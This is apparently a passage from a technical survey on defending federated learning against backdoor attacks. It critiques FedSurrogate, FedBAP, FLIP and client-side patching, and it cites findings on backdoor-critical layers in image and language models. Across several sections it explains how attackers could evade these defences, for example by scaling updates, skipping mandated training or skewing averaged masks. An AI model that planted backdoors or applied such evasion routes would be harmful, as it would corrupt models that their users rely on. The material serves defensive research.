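Clustering clients by their whole models can miss a change in a small layer, while scoring every layer separately leaves the server with many results to combine. As a compromise, FedSurrogate (Abacha et al., May 2026) has the server pick the few layers on which clients disagree most in each round, cluster the clients on those layers alone, and then try to correct mistakes in the clustering. This assumes that a backdoor depends on only a few layers and that disagreement between clients identifies those layers.

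### Evidence for critical layers

Zhuang, Yu and colleagues tested the first assumption in *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers* (2023, presented at ICLR 2024) by swapping layers between a clean model and a backdoored copy of it. They started with a small five-layer image classifier. When they replaced one layer of the backdoored model with its clean counterpart, the backdoor kept working unless that layer was the first fully connected one, in which every output depends on every input. Putting the backdoored version of that layer into the clean model was enough to make it respond to the trigger, but putting in all the other backdoored layers together was not.

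Larger networks usually have several critical layers. In ResNet-18, a common image classifier, Zhuang and colleagues found between four and ten among 62, counting weights and biases as separate layers. The number depended on the learning rate and the length of training, but the type of trigger mattered more. A fixed pixel pattern made about 9% of the layers with weights critical, always including the final layer. A trigger that varied from picture to picture made 17 of them critical, or 41%. With a photo filter applied to the whole picture as the trigger, only three convolutional layers were critical and the final layer was not. The final layer was also not critical in BERT and DistilBERT, two language models that the researchers trained to classify text. A defence that inspects only the final layer, as FedGrad mostly does, would therefore not inspect any of the critical layers for some backdoors.

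Work on larger language models also suggests that checking only the final layer is not enough. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) describes backdoors as usually spread over several layers, and cites earlier findings that they concentrate in the middle and later ones. The method in *Plato's Form* (2026) looks for the layer where a measure of backdoor behaviour rises sharply, then repairs only the layers above it. Those layers may make up a large part of the network, so the idea that a backdoor sits in "a few layers" fits some image classifiers better than language models.

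### How FedSurrogate selects layers

Zhuang and colleagues could identify critical layers because they had the trigger and both versions of the model. A server has only the clients' updates, so FedSurrogate uses disagreement as a substitute. For each layer ℓ, it computes the average cosine distance over all pairs of the N clients:

d_ℓ = 2/(N(N − 1)) · Σ_{i<j} (1 − cos(Δ_i^ℓ, Δ_j^ℓ))

It divides each result by the median over all layers to get a relative score, d̃_ℓ. In principle, a layer is critical if

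d̃_ℓ > 1 + σ · MAD(d̃)

where σ sets how strict the selection is and MAD is the median absolute deviation. In their experiments, Abacha and colleagues instead take the five layers with the highest scores, which keeps the number of layers constant from round to round.

Here is an example with invented scores for a network of nine layers:

| Layer | Average distance d_ℓ | Relative score d̃_ℓ | Among the top five |
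|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | No |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.60 | No |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.75 | No |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.90 | No |
| 5 | 0.40 | 1.00 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.44 | 1.10 | Yes |
| 7 | 0.52 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 8 | 0.48 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 9 | 0.80 | 2.00 | Yes |

The MAD of the relative scores is 0.25. With σ = 2 the limit would be 1.5, and only layer 9 would qualify. The top-five rule also selects layers 5 to 8, even though layer 5 is exactly at the median. It leaves out layer 4, so the clustering would miss a backdoor there.

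The server joins each client's five selected layers into one vector, computes the cosine distances between these vectors, and runs HDBSCAN on the distances. It provisionally trusts the clients in the largest cluster and treats all others as suspects. The algorithm listing sets no minimum size for this cluster, but Abacha and colleagues write in their description that it must contain at least N/2 + 1 clients. With 20 clients, that means 11, the same majority as in FLAME.

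Joining the selected layers can let the largest ones dominate the comparison, as in whole-update checks but on a smaller scale. In a ResNet-18 for ten classes, the final layer has 5,120 weights, while each of the largest convolutional layers has about 2.4 million. If every weight changed by the same amount, the final layer would count for about 1/460 as much as one of those layers in the cosine similarity. Weights in the final layer may well change more than others, but the method doesn't guarantee this. Computing a distance for each selected layer and averaging the five distances would give the layers equal influence.

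### Disagreement can come from honest data

Clients can disagree about a layer because some of them are malicious or because their data differ. The average distance does not separate these causes. With four malicious clients among 20, only 64 of the 190 pairs consist of one honest and one malicious client. Suppose a backdoor makes those 64 pairs perpendicular in some layer, a distance of 1.0, while all other pairs have a distance of 0.2. The layer's average is then

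(126 × 0.2 + 64 × 1.0) / 190 = 0.47

A layer with no backdoor would rank higher than the backdoored one if differences in the clients' data put every pair 0.6 apart. With a single malicious client, only 19 pairs match a malicious client with an honest one, and the backdoored layer's average distance falls to 0.28.

Honest clients tend to differ more in later layers. *No Fear of Heterogeneity* (2021) compared ten clients with non-IID shares of CIFAR-10 and no attacker. It used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two networks represent the same inputs. Similarity was lower in deeper layers and lowest in the final one. *Optimizing Personalized Federated Learning through Adaptive Layer-Wise Learning* (2024) found the same pattern among 20 clients, in both a small network and ResNet-18. According to *PLayer-FL* (2025), the difference between early and late layers is already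 clear after one pass over the data, which matters because clients often train only briefly in each round.

CKA compares what layers compute, whereas FedSurrogate compares the directions of updates, so these results are only indirect evidence. *FedClust* (2024) compares the weights themselves. It divided ten honest clients into two groups with different classes of images and trained VGG16, a 16-layer network. The distances between the clients' final-layer weights clearly showed the two groups, but the distances in two convolutional layers did not. *FedClust* uses the final-layer distances to group clients by their data, with no attacker involved.

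In a round without an attack, FedSurrogate could therefore select the final layer because the clients hold different classes, and then separate honest clients by the classes they hold. During an attack, selecting the final layer would often be correct, since it is critical for many image backdoors. But honest clients also differ especially strongly in that layer, so clustering on it could produce more false positives for the next stage to correct.

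Clients' versions of a critical layer can also differ too little to reveal an attack on it. Zhuang and colleagues measured the distances between clients' layers on IID data when malicious clients had changed only the critical layers of ResNet-18. The malicious clients' final layer was easy to distinguish from that of honest clients, but their critical convolutional layers deviated only slightly. Ranking layers by disagreement might therefore select the final layer and leave the critical convolutional layers unchecked.

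A server can rely less on choosing the right layers by combining layer measurements with other evidence. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026) proposes FedMAST, a defence that computes 22 statistics for every client. Some describe layers, such as the final layer's share of the update's total length, and others describe the whole update. FedMAST combines them into three scores: one compares the client with the current round, one compares it with past updates, and one checks pairs of statistics that should normally agree. It normally flags a client if at least two scores are too high, though a separate test for slow changes over many rounds can also exclude a client. The layers are fixed in advance, mostly near the end of the network, so the server does not have to guess in each round where a backdoor might be, but it could miss one in other layers. The paper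 reports an average attack success rate of 1.51% over complete training runs.

### Scoring clients a second time

FedSurrogate's second stage checks the trusted clients for attackers and the suspects for honest clients. It uses a fixed set of layers so that scores from different rounds are comparable. In ResNet-18, this set contains part of the second convolutional stage, all of the third and the final layer, but not the fourth stage, which holds three quarters of the network's parameters.

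For client j, let w_j be the parameters in these layers and g_j their change since the start of the round. The averages over all clients, w* and g*, give more weight to clients with more training examples. The alignment score is

ŝ_j = cos(w_j − w*, g*)

The server rescales the scores so that the lowest in each round is 0 and the highest is 1, and keeps each client's average over all rounds so far. It then makes two corrections:

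1. It moves a trusted client to the suspects if its average score exceeds q₃ + 1.5(q₃ − q₁), where q₁ and q₃ are the first and third quartiles of the trusted clients' scores. If the quartiles are 0.2 and 0.3, the limit is 0.45.
2. It restores a suspect if its average score is at most ε = min(ζ, median of the suspects' scores). Abacha and colleagues set ζ to 0.4. Restored clients have a weight of 0.7 in the final average, compared with 1 for clients that the server trusted throughout.

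Both corrections treat a high score as suspicious. Yet Abacha and colleagues write that honest clients score high, because they share the average client's objective, and that attackers score low. The formula itself explains why the algorithm can work despite this description. All clients start from the same global model, so w_j − w* is equal to g_j − g*, and

ŝ_j = cos(g_j − g*, g*)

This score is positive when a client has moved further than average in the shared direction and negative when it has moved less. For example, let the average update be (1, 0). A client with the update (0.8, 0.4) differs from it by (−0.2, 0.4) and scores −0.45. If the client doubles its update to (1.6, 0.8), the difference is (0.6, 0.8) and the score is 0.60. Both updates point in the same direction, so the score depends heavily on length.

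In the experiments, malicious clients made five passes over their data in each round, and honest clients made two. More training usually produces a longer update, so attackers would tend to score high, as the algorithm requires. A test of the threshold ζ supports this. When Abacha and colleagues raised ζ from 0.1 to 0.4, the server restored more low-scoring suspects, and the false-positive rate fell from 24.7% to 3.7%. The true-positive rate stayed at 99.8%, so those suspects must have been almost all honest.

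The second stage may therefore partly detect extra training instead of the backdoor. A comparison in which malicious clients also made two passes would help to settle this. FedGrad's soft filter uses nearly the same formula as the second stage's score, but with the opposite sign, and it also treats high scores as suspicious. Attackers would therefore have to fall behind the average in one defence and run ahead of it in the other, which is hard to explain.

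The restoring rule also behaves differently from how Abacha and colleagues describe it. They say that it becomes stricter under a strong attack and more generous when most suspects are honest. Suppose the suspects are three honest clients with scores of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 and four attackers with scores between 0.80 and 0.95. The median is 0.80, so ε is 0.4 and the server restores all three honest clients. If the suspects are instead six honest clients with scores of 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35 and two attackers with scores above 0.80, the median is 0.275 and the server restores only four of the six. Because ε never exceeds the median, the rule can restore at most about half of the suspects. In a round without attackers, the other half would be false positives.

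Another weakness is that the reference average includes the malicious clients. Abacha and colleagues argue that using all clients prevents coordinated attackers from biasing it. This is safer than averaging only the suspects, most of whom may be malicious, but attackers can still influence the average. If four of 20 clients were attackers, and their five passes made their updates 2.5 times as long as honest ones, they would contribute 10 of the 26 units of length in the average, or 38%. Exaggerating the size of their datasets would increase this share. A median for each parameter, or an average of clipped updates, would be harder to shift.

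Averaging scores over time protects an honest client that looks unusual in a single round, but it also protects an attacker with a good record, as in FedGrad. If a client scores 0.2 in each of nine honest rounds and then 1.0 in each attack, its average would stay within the restoring limit of 0.4 for three attacks, unless the suspects' median is lower.

### Replacing layers instead of excluding clients

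Most filters discard the updates of flagged clients. FedSurrogate keeps part of them, on the grounds that a malicious client has also learned something useful about the main task. For each flagged client f, the server finds the closest client among those it trusts or has restored, using the cosine distances from the first stage. This client is the donor, d*. The server then builds a surrogate model:

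- in the five selected layers, the surrogate has the donor's parameters, θ_{d*}^ℓ;
- in all other layers, it has the flagged client's own parameters, θ_f^ℓ.

The surrogate enters the average with a weight of 0.3. If the server trusts all 16 honest clients and flags all four attackers, the weights add up to 16 + 4 × 0.3 = 17.2. Each surrogate then has 1.7% of the total weight, and the four together have 7%. In ordinary averaging, each client has 5%.

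The server averages each layer separately, so a surrogate doesn't need to work as a complete network. In the selected layers, it only counts the donor's parameters a second time, at reduced weight. In the other layers, the attackers still contribute 7% of the average, about a third of their share without a defence. The protection therefore depends on which layers the server selects. If a trigger makes 17 layers critical and the server replaces five, at least 12 critical layers from each detected attacker still enter the global model.

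*Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching* (2025) provides some support for replacing layers, as well as a reason for caution. It studies a simple network of two layers, W₁ and W₂, whose training on poisoned data changes them by ΔW₁ and ΔW₂. If the network is linear, the effect of the backdoor is

B = W₂ΔW₁ + ΔW₂W₁ + a smaller term

Restoring the first layer removes the term with ΔW₁ but leaves ΔW₂W₁ in place. Partial replacement therefore weakens a backdoor but may not remove it. The study found that swapping layers between models disrupts backdoors more than averaging the models does. FedSurrogate averages after the swap, so this comparison does not directly apply to it.

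The method as described also doesn't limit the length of an update. If an attacker multiplied its update by ten and the server flagged it, the layers the server didn't replace would still enter the average at ten times their usual size. With a weight of 0.3, they would have three times the influence of an honest client's layers. Clipping every update before aggregation, as AlignIns and FLAME do, would be a simple remedy.

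### FedSurrogate's results

Abacha and colleagues trained ResNet-18 for 100 rounds with 20 clients, all of which took part in every round. Four were malicious, and the Dirichlet parameter was 0.5. These are the results for FedSurrogate:

| Dataset | Attack | Main-task accuracy | Attack success | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Centralised | 87.92% | 1.59% | 99.8% | 9.1% |
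| CIFAR-10 | DBA | 88.10% | 1.66% | 99.5% | 5.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Neurotoxin | 86.93% | 2.06% | 99.0% | 8.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Centralised | 66.66% | 0.24% | 99.3% | 5.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | DBA | 66.58% | 0.18% | 99.8% | 2.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Neurotoxin | 66.81% | 0.31% | 98.8% | 7.9% |

An attack success rate near 2% on CIFAR-10 is about what ordinary classification errors would produce. At a false-positive rate of 9.1%, the server flagged about one or two of the 16 honest clients per round. Accuracy was on average 2.4 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 3.1 points lower on CIFAR-100 than in undefended training under the same attacks. On IID CIFAR-10 data, the defence kept attack success below 0.5% and accuracy above 91%.

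The results also held when Abacha and colleagues increased the number of clients from 20 to 100 and kept a fifth of them malicious. The centralised attack succeeded between 1.39% and 2.49% of the time. Accuracy fell to 77.44% with 100 clients, but it reached only 79.95% without any attack or defence, so most of the loss came from splitting the data among more clients.

On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the false-positive rate was only 1.1% to 1.2%. These tests are weak evidence that selecting layers helps, because the network had just four layers. Choosing the top five would select all of them, unless the server counts weights and biases separately.

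Abacha and colleagues ran an ablation, a test that adds or removes components one at a time, under the centralised attack on CIFAR-10. Every component increased main-task accuracy, and restoring honest suspects increased it most, by 1.56 points. This suggests that the clustering stage excludes many useful clients and that a good part of FedSurrogate's advantage comes from correcting this. The ablation does not show whether disagreement picks the right layers. Testing that would require comparing the five selected layers with five random ones, or measuring how often the selection contains the layers that Zhuang and colleagues' exchange test identifies as critical.

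Another test compared two ways for the server to find donors. Accuracy was 87.92% with cosine similarity and 85.86% with Euclidean distance, while attack success was practically the same. Abacha and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to a better match in direction. But surrogates make up only roughly a tenth of the average, and the choice of donor affects only their selected layers, so a difference of two points is surprisingly large. Random variation between training runs may account for some of it.

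Abacha and colleagues report no spread across repeated runs. The true-positive rates in their table are all multiples of 0.25% before rounding, as a single run with four attackers over 100 rounds would produce. With ζ at 0.4, the false-positive rate was 3.7% in the threshold test on CIFAR-10 but between 5.2% and 9.1% in the main results. *When Does Trust Help?* (2026) tests backdoor defences in systems that detect network intrusions. In one of its settings with very unequal data, the estimated attack success rate against a defence rose from 36% with three runs to 48% with six. Differences of a point or two between versions of FedSurrogate are therefore uncertain, though variation of that size could not explain a fall in attack success from 99.77% to 1.59%.

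### What happens as attackers approach half

FedSurrogate blocks the backdoor on CIFAR-10 with up to 35% malicious clients, weakens at 40% and fails at 45%. Layer selection is unlikely to cause this decline. The proportion of client pairs with one honest and one malicious member grows from 34% with four attackers to 51% with eight, so a backdoored layer should stand out more.

The majority rule is a more likely explanation. A trusted cluster needs 11 of the 20 clients. At a malicious share of 35%, 13 clients are honest, so the cluster can leave out two of them and still reach 11 without including an attacker. It can leave out only one at 40% and none at 45%. With non-IID data, some honest client will often lie far from the rest, and HDBSCAN then has to include attackers to reach a majority.

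The second stage can remove a few attackers from the trusted cluster but not many. Its limit depends on the third quartile of the scores, which becomes an attacker's score once more than a quarter of the cluster is malicious. Suppose the cluster contains all 20 clients, and the 11 honest clients each score 0.2 while the nine attackers each score 0.9. The limit is then 0.9 + 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.95. No score can exceed 1, so the server removes nobody, and all nine attackers enter the average at full weight.

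## Data augmentation and other ways of adding variety to client training

Most of the defences described so far begin when the server compares the updates that clients send after training. Clients can also train in ways that make a backdoor harder to plant. The easiest candidate to adopt is data augmentation, which trains a model on altered copies of the training images and is already standard practice for improving accuracy.

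Augmentation could help against backdoors by weakening the link that the model learns between the trigger and the attacker's label. This has good experimental support, though only outside federated learning. Augmentation could also change how much honest updates differ from one another, so that a malicious update stands out, but this could easily backfire.

### From flips to mixed pictures

The simplest augmentations flip a picture, crop it or add random noise, and leave the label alone. Cutout blanks out a randomly placed square.

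Stronger methods combine two pictures and their labels. Mixup blends them:

x̄ = λx_i + (1 − λ)x_j and ȳ = λy_i + (1 − λ)y_j

The weight λ is a random number between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.7, a picture of a ship and a picture of a cat are blended into one picture with the label "70% ship, 30% cat". CutMix pastes a rectangle from one picture onto another and splits the label in proportion to area. A 16×16 square covers a quarter of a CIFAR-10 picture, so a ship picture with a square of that size from a cat picture gets the label "75% ship, 25% cat". MaxUp makes several altered copies of each picture and trains on the one with the highest loss.

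### Results from centralised training

The main evidence comes from centralised training, where one party holds all the data. Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, put a 4×4 patch on CIFAR-10 pictures of one class and tested whether the patch then made the model assign other pictures to that class. A longer version, *DP-InstaHide* (Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues, 2021), repeated the test with 20 runs per setting:

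| Training | Attack success, 10% of the class patched | Main-task accuracy | Attack success, whole class patched | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 45.6% | 94.3% | 98.3% | 85.0% |
| Mixup | 23.9% | 94.4% | 99.8% | 85.3% |
| CutMix | 7.0% | 95.1% | 14.1% | 94.2% |

Mixup fails when the whole class carries the patch. If every automobile has the patch, a mixed image that is 70% automobile shows it at 70% strength, and the patch still predicts the label perfectly. CutMix often removes the patch but leaves part of the automobile, so the model has to learn what automobiles look like. The size of the benefit is uncertain, since attack success under CutMix was 36% rather than 14.1% in the 2020 experiment, which had only four runs.

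An attacker who knows about the augmentation can partly work around it. In 2020, Borgnia and colleagues tested this with Witches' Brew, an attack that subtly alters training pictures so that the model misclassifies one chosen picture, without any trigger. Mixing four pictures at a time reduced the attack's success rate from 90% to 5%, but the rate rose to 55% when the attacker prepared the poison on a model trained with the same mixing. MaxUp with cutout was the most effective defence against this kind of adaptive attack, limiting its success rate to 20%. However, it also lowered the model's accuracy from 92.08% to 86.05%, which is hard to reconcile with the phrase "Without an Accuracy Tradeoff" in the paper's title.

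Later work found a similar benefit in self-supervised learning, where a model learns from unlabelled pictures. *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking* (2023) reports that a variant of CutMix made attack success "sufficiently low" and worked well with methods that remove poisoned pictures.

These results don't carry over directly to federated learning. In the centralised experiments, the defender augmented the poisoned pictures. In federated learning those pictures are on the attacker's devices, so an honest client that runs CutMix only cuts up pictures without a trigger. The patched pictures in the backdoor table also kept their correct labels, whereas the federated attacks described earlier change the labels.

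No published work seems to test plain augmentation as a defence against federated backdoors. The federated methods in *A Survey on Mixup Augmentations and Beyond* (2024) use mixup to protect privacy or to cope with differences between clients' data. In *Improving Generalization in Federated Learning by Seeking Flat Minima* (2022), clients train with mixup or cutout to improve accuracy.

### More variety can hide an attacker

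The second idea depends on whether augmentation narrows or widens the spread of honest updates. Suppose a server gives each client one score and flags any score at least three median absolute deviations (MADs) from the median. Six clients are honest, and a malicious one scores 0.72:

| | Honest scores | Median of all seven | Three MADs | Malicious client's distance from the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
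| Narrow spread | 0.57, 0.58, 0.59, 0.61, 0.62, 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Wide spread | 0.45, 0.50, 0.55, 0.65, 0.70, 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.07 |

The server catches the malicious client in the first case. In the second, the same score is closer to the median than most honest scores are. The attacker could raise its score to almost 0.95 without being flagged, compared with almost 0.67 under the narrow spread.

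Research on Byzantine clients also favours a narrow spread of honest gradients. *Federated Variance-Reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent with Robustness to Byzantine Attacks* (2019) found that the same attacks do less damage when honest gradients vary less, so it proposes a training method that reduces their noise. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) describes an attack in which colluding clients shift the average in proportion to the standard deviation of the honest gradients, while keeping every malicious gradient within the normal range.

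A simplified calculation helps to show what augmentation does to the spread. Suppose each client computes one average gradient from m pictures, with k altered copies of each. For a single parameter, the variance between clients is

B + V/m + A/(mk)

B is the variance due to lasting differences between the clients' data, V the variance between pictures on the same client, and A the variance between altered copies of the same picture. With B = 0.04, V = 4, A = 4 and m = 100, the total variance is 0.08 without augmentation. Using one randomly altered copy per picture raises it to 0.12, while using four raises it only to 0.09. If augmentation only added randomness, it would always increase the total variance.

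But augmentation also changes the average gradient of each picture, which can change B and V. In *Drawing Multiple Augmentation Samples Per Image During Training Efficiently Decreases Test Error*, Fort, Brock and colleagues (2021) separated this effect from the added randomness by varying the number of altered copies of each picture. On CIFAR-100, their network reached 61.4% accuracy without augmentation, 74.1% with one altered copy per picture and 74.3% with 16. Nearly all of the benefit therefore comes from the change in the average, and the randomness slightly hurts. To get accurate clients with a narrow spread, a server could have them use several copies per picture, though this takes more computation. However, Fort and colleagues trained centrally and did not measure differences between clients.

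Theory gives no general answer either. Huang, Orbanz and Austern (2022), in *Data Augmentation in the Underparameterized and Overparameterized Regimes*, prove that augmentation reduces the variance of a simple average only if the transformations don't increase the variance of the data. For more complicated estimates, the variance can grow even when the transformed data have the same distribution as the originals. A client's update after several passes of training is one of these more complicated estimates.

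Non-IID data make B large, and ordinary augmentation does little to reduce it. A client that has only pictures of ships will still have only ships after flipping, cropping or mixing them. To add the missing classes, clients would have to share something about their data. In FedMix, a method covered by the mixup survey, clients exchange averages of their pictures and mix those in, which gives up some privacy. FedDAB's training penalty narrows the spread more directly and needs no such exchange.

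### Giving honest clients a trigger to train on

Honest clients can't cut up a trigger they have never seen, but they may be able to reconstruct it from the global model. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *FLIP*, had honest clients search the model for a small pattern that changes its predictions. A pattern consists of a mask M, which sets where and how strongly it covers the picture, and the pixel values Δx:

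A(x) = (1 − M)·x + M·Δx

The client looks for the mask and values that minimise

error(A(x), target class) + λ‖M‖

The second term keeps the mask small. Making a model classify most pictures as automobiles normally requires changing a large area of each picture, but if the model has a backdoor, the nine pixels of a red square may be enough. The client stamps the pattern it finds onto clean pictures, keeps their correct labels and trains on them. In *FLIP*, the finished model also rejects inputs that it classifies with low confidence.

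This is adversarial training. Unlike the flips and mixtures used in plain augmentation, which don't depend on what the model has learned, the reconstructed patterns target a weakness of the current model. Zhang and colleagues report attack success of around 15% when malicious clients took part throughout training, compared with 100% in most cases for earlier defences. They also prove, but only for a single-layer model, that the method reduces attack success if the reconstructed trigger is close enough to the real one.

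### FedBAP

Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FedBAP*, build on the same idea with what they call benign adversarial perturbations. The defence starts halfway through training, in round 100 of 200, and has four steps:

1. Each client searches every class for the smallest mask that makes the model assign at least 90% of stamped pictures to that class. The server averages the clients' best masks and keeps the pixels where the average is at least 0.5.
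2. Within this shared mask, each client finds its own pattern. It chooses the pixel values that most change the network's internal representation of a picture, measured by cosine similarity.
3. In every later round, the selected clients make ten passes over stamped pictures with correct labels, then two ordinary passes over their data. During the ten passes they multiply the training error by a scaling factor.
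4. The clients report their errors on the stamped pictures, and the server adjusts the scaling factor to stop the effect from fading as the model adapts.

The server then averages the updates from all clients. It needs only averages of the updates, masks and errors, so in principle the method could work with secure aggregation.

Yan and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten of them malicious, and drew ten clients per round. The malicious clients poisoned half their data with a 5×5 trigger. Besides a fixed patch, the tests included the layer-poisoning attack by Zhuang and colleagues, which targets critical layers, and A3FL, which adapts its trigger to survive attempts to unlearn it. The table gives average attack success over the last 20 rounds on non-IID data, with accuracy under the fixed-patch attack:

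| Defence | Fixed patch | Layer poisoning | A3FL | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.88% | 91.29% | 100.00% | 85.77% |
| FLAME | 93.39% | 95.61% | 100.00% | 78.00% |
| FLIP | 4.37% | 8.60% | 100.00% | 85.95% |
| FedBAP | 1.55% | 2.26% | 2.40% | 89.98% |

FedBAP's clearest advantage over FLIP is against A3FL. It is also steadier. Under layer poisoning, attack success against FLIP reached 36.89% in its worst round, compared with 4.22% against FedBAP. The data split was probably only mildly unequal, because its parameter h was 0.9, where 1.0 means IID. This h is not the Dirichlet parameter, so the results aren't directly comparable with those at a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5 or 0.9.

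Removing components under the fixed-patch attack gave a surprising result:

| Version | Attack success | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 97.88% | 85.77% |
| Without adaptive scaling | 97.28% | 89.50% |
| With a random pattern in the mask | 2.25% | 89.15% |
| Full FedBAP | 1.55% | 89.98% |

A random pattern works almost as well as an optimised one, although Yan and colleagues describe every component as essential. The trigger's location is what matters. The honest clients seem to train the model to ignore the pixels there, as cutout would if it always blanked out that area. A trigger that covers the whole picture, such as a photo filter, would probably be harder to counter this way.

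Without adaptive scaling, training on stamped pictures barely affects the backdoor. Scaling up the error makes honest clients take larger steps, which also gives them more influence relative to the attackers. The paper has no experiment that scales up the error on unaltered pictures, which would show how much of the protection comes from this extra influence. The higher accuracy may simply come from extra training, since FedBAP clients make 12 passes per round while undefended ones make two. Finding the mask also takes 100 passes for each class, or 1,000 passes on CIFAR-10, which is a lot for a phone.

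With up to 40% malicious clients, attack success stayed below 3% for the fixed patch and below 6% for the other two attacks. To get these results, Yan and colleagues raised the step size, which controls the scaling factor, from 1 to 1.5 for layer poisoning and to 3 for A3FL. Against A3FL with 40% malicious clients, the backdoor returned at smaller step sizes, and accuracy fell noticeably at 4. An operator who doesn't know which attack to expect would have trouble choosing the right value.

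Attackers could also interfere with the defence itself, a possibility Yan and colleagues did not test. The server averages all clients' masks. If the 60% of clients that are honest give a trigger pixel a value of 0.8 and the other 40% report 0, the average is 0.48 and the server drops that pixel. Malicious clients could also report false errors to influence the scaling factor.

### Client-side patching

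FedBAP works while the attack is still going on, whereas the method in *Client-Side Patching against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Molina-Coronado, 2024) repairs the model after the last round. Molina-Coronado presents it as the first client-side defence against federated backdoors to use adversarial learning, although FLIP had done something similar two years earlier.

During training, each honest client takes every class s in its data and looks for the class t that a small added pattern can most easily turn it into. It optimises the pattern δ to minimise

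error(x + δ, t) + error(x, s) + ω‖δ‖₁

The middle term is meant to preserve accuracy on clean pictures, but it doesn't contain δ, so it has no effect on the search. At the end of training, the client stamps the patterns onto pictures from the matching classes, keeps the correct labels, and trains the global model on these and its clean pictures. The patterns never leave the client, so attackers can't use them to find areas that remain unpatched.

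Molina-Coronado tested the method on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with a small network of about 165,000 parameters and 40% malicious clients. These are the results for 20 clients and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5:

| Dataset | Attack | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, patched | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Model replacement | 99.1% | 6.4% | 97.8% | 95.4% |
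| MNIST | DBA | 99.2% | 4.2% | 97.8% | 96.4% |
| MNIST | Neurotoxin | 83.6% | 0% | 97.6% | 95.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Model replacement | 98.4% | 0.4% | 86.9% | 86.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | DBA | 98.8% | 0.2% | 85.8% | 84.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Neurotoxin | 56.4% | 0.4% | 85.7% | 83.3% |

According to the paper's conclusion, attack success is below 3%, but three of its results are higher, including 3.9% for model replacement on IID Fashion-MNIST. Patching raised the share of clean digits that the model misclassified from 2.2% to 4.6% under model replacement on MNIST.

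With IID data and 100 clients, patching kept attack success at or below 3.9%, while LFighter, which clusters updates, kept it at 0% against all three attacks. On the non-IID data, however, model replacement and DBA succeeded at least 98% of the time against LFighter. The IID results for Neurotoxin mean little, because the attack succeeded only 10.2% of the time on MNIST and 1.6% on Fashion-MNIST without any defence.

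It is also unclear who receives the repaired model. If each honest client patches its own copy, the server's model still contains the backdoor, as does every copy the server later gives to others. If the server averages the patched copies, malicious clients can contribute to that final average too.

### Malicious clients can skip the training

A server can ask all clients to use CutMix or to train on stamped pictures, but it can't see whether they do. Some research assumes they will. *Adversarially Guided Stateful Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Deep Learning* (2024) considers "honest-but-malicious" clients, which poison their data but otherwise follow the protocol. Under that assumption, CutMix would make attackers cut up their own triggers. Zhang and colleagues assume that the defender has no control over malicious clients, and Yan and colleagues allow attackers to modify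 their model's weights directly. Yet the FedBAP algorithm runs the protective training on every selected client. The paper does not say whether the malicious clients in its experiments skipped this training, and if they did not, the results are too favourable.

If attackers do skip the training, the honest clients have to outweigh them. Suppose a fraction p of the clients each push the model towards the backdoor with strength s, and every honest client pushes back with strength h. The two sides balance when

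h = s · p/(1 − p)

Each honest client has to push back about a ninth as hard as an attacker pushes if 10% of clients are malicious, and two thirds as hard if 40% are. If each attacker multiplies its update by ten, these figures rise to 1.1 and 6.7 times the attacker's original strength. FedBAP would therefore probably benefit from clipping, which it doesn't include.

The server could also make the corrections itself, but it needs suitable data or another model to learn from. *A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach for Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) uses CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, as the other model.

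Combining protective training with a filter on the server may cause new problems. The second stage of FedSurrogate, the defence by Abacha and colleagues, treats clients as suspicious when they move further than average in the shared direction. If honest clients made FedBAP's ten extra passes and attackers skipped them, the attackers would tend to move less than average. FedSurrogate would then probably give the attackers low scores and restore them to the trusted group.

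## When honest clients hold very different data

Defences that compare clients usually do worse on non-IID data. For example, the two direction checks in AlignIns stopped a backdoor on IID data, but without clipping they let it through almost half the time on non-IID data. A server that looks for unusual updates may flag honest clients, miss attackers, or both.

### How unequal class shares pull updates apart

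The effect is easiest to calculate in the final layer, where the gradient for the row of class r is (p_r − y_r)R. Suppose that every picture has about the same representation R. Averaged over a client's data, a training step then adds to row r a multiple of

(s_r − p_r) R

where s_r is the share of the client's pictures with label r, and p_r is the average probability that the model gives to that class. Here are four clients whose model gives each of three classes a probability of 1/3:

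| Client | Labels: cat, ship, automobile | Change to each row, as a multiple of R |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, mostly cats | 80%, 10%, 10% | 0.47, −0.23, −0.23 |
| Honest, mostly ships | 10%, 80%, 10% | −0.23, 0.47, −0.23 |
| Honest, mostly automobiles | 10%, 10%, 80% | −0.23, −0.23, 0.47 |
| Malicious, equal classes, relabels 70% of cats and ships as automobiles | 10%, 10%, 80% | −0.23, −0.23, 0.47 |

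The cat and ship clients are both honest, but their updates have a cosine similarity of −0.5, which means they are 120 degrees apart. The malicious client's update is identical to the honest automobile client's. Real representations vary from picture to picture, so these two updates would not match exactly, but they could easily be closer to each other than the honest clients' updates are to one another.

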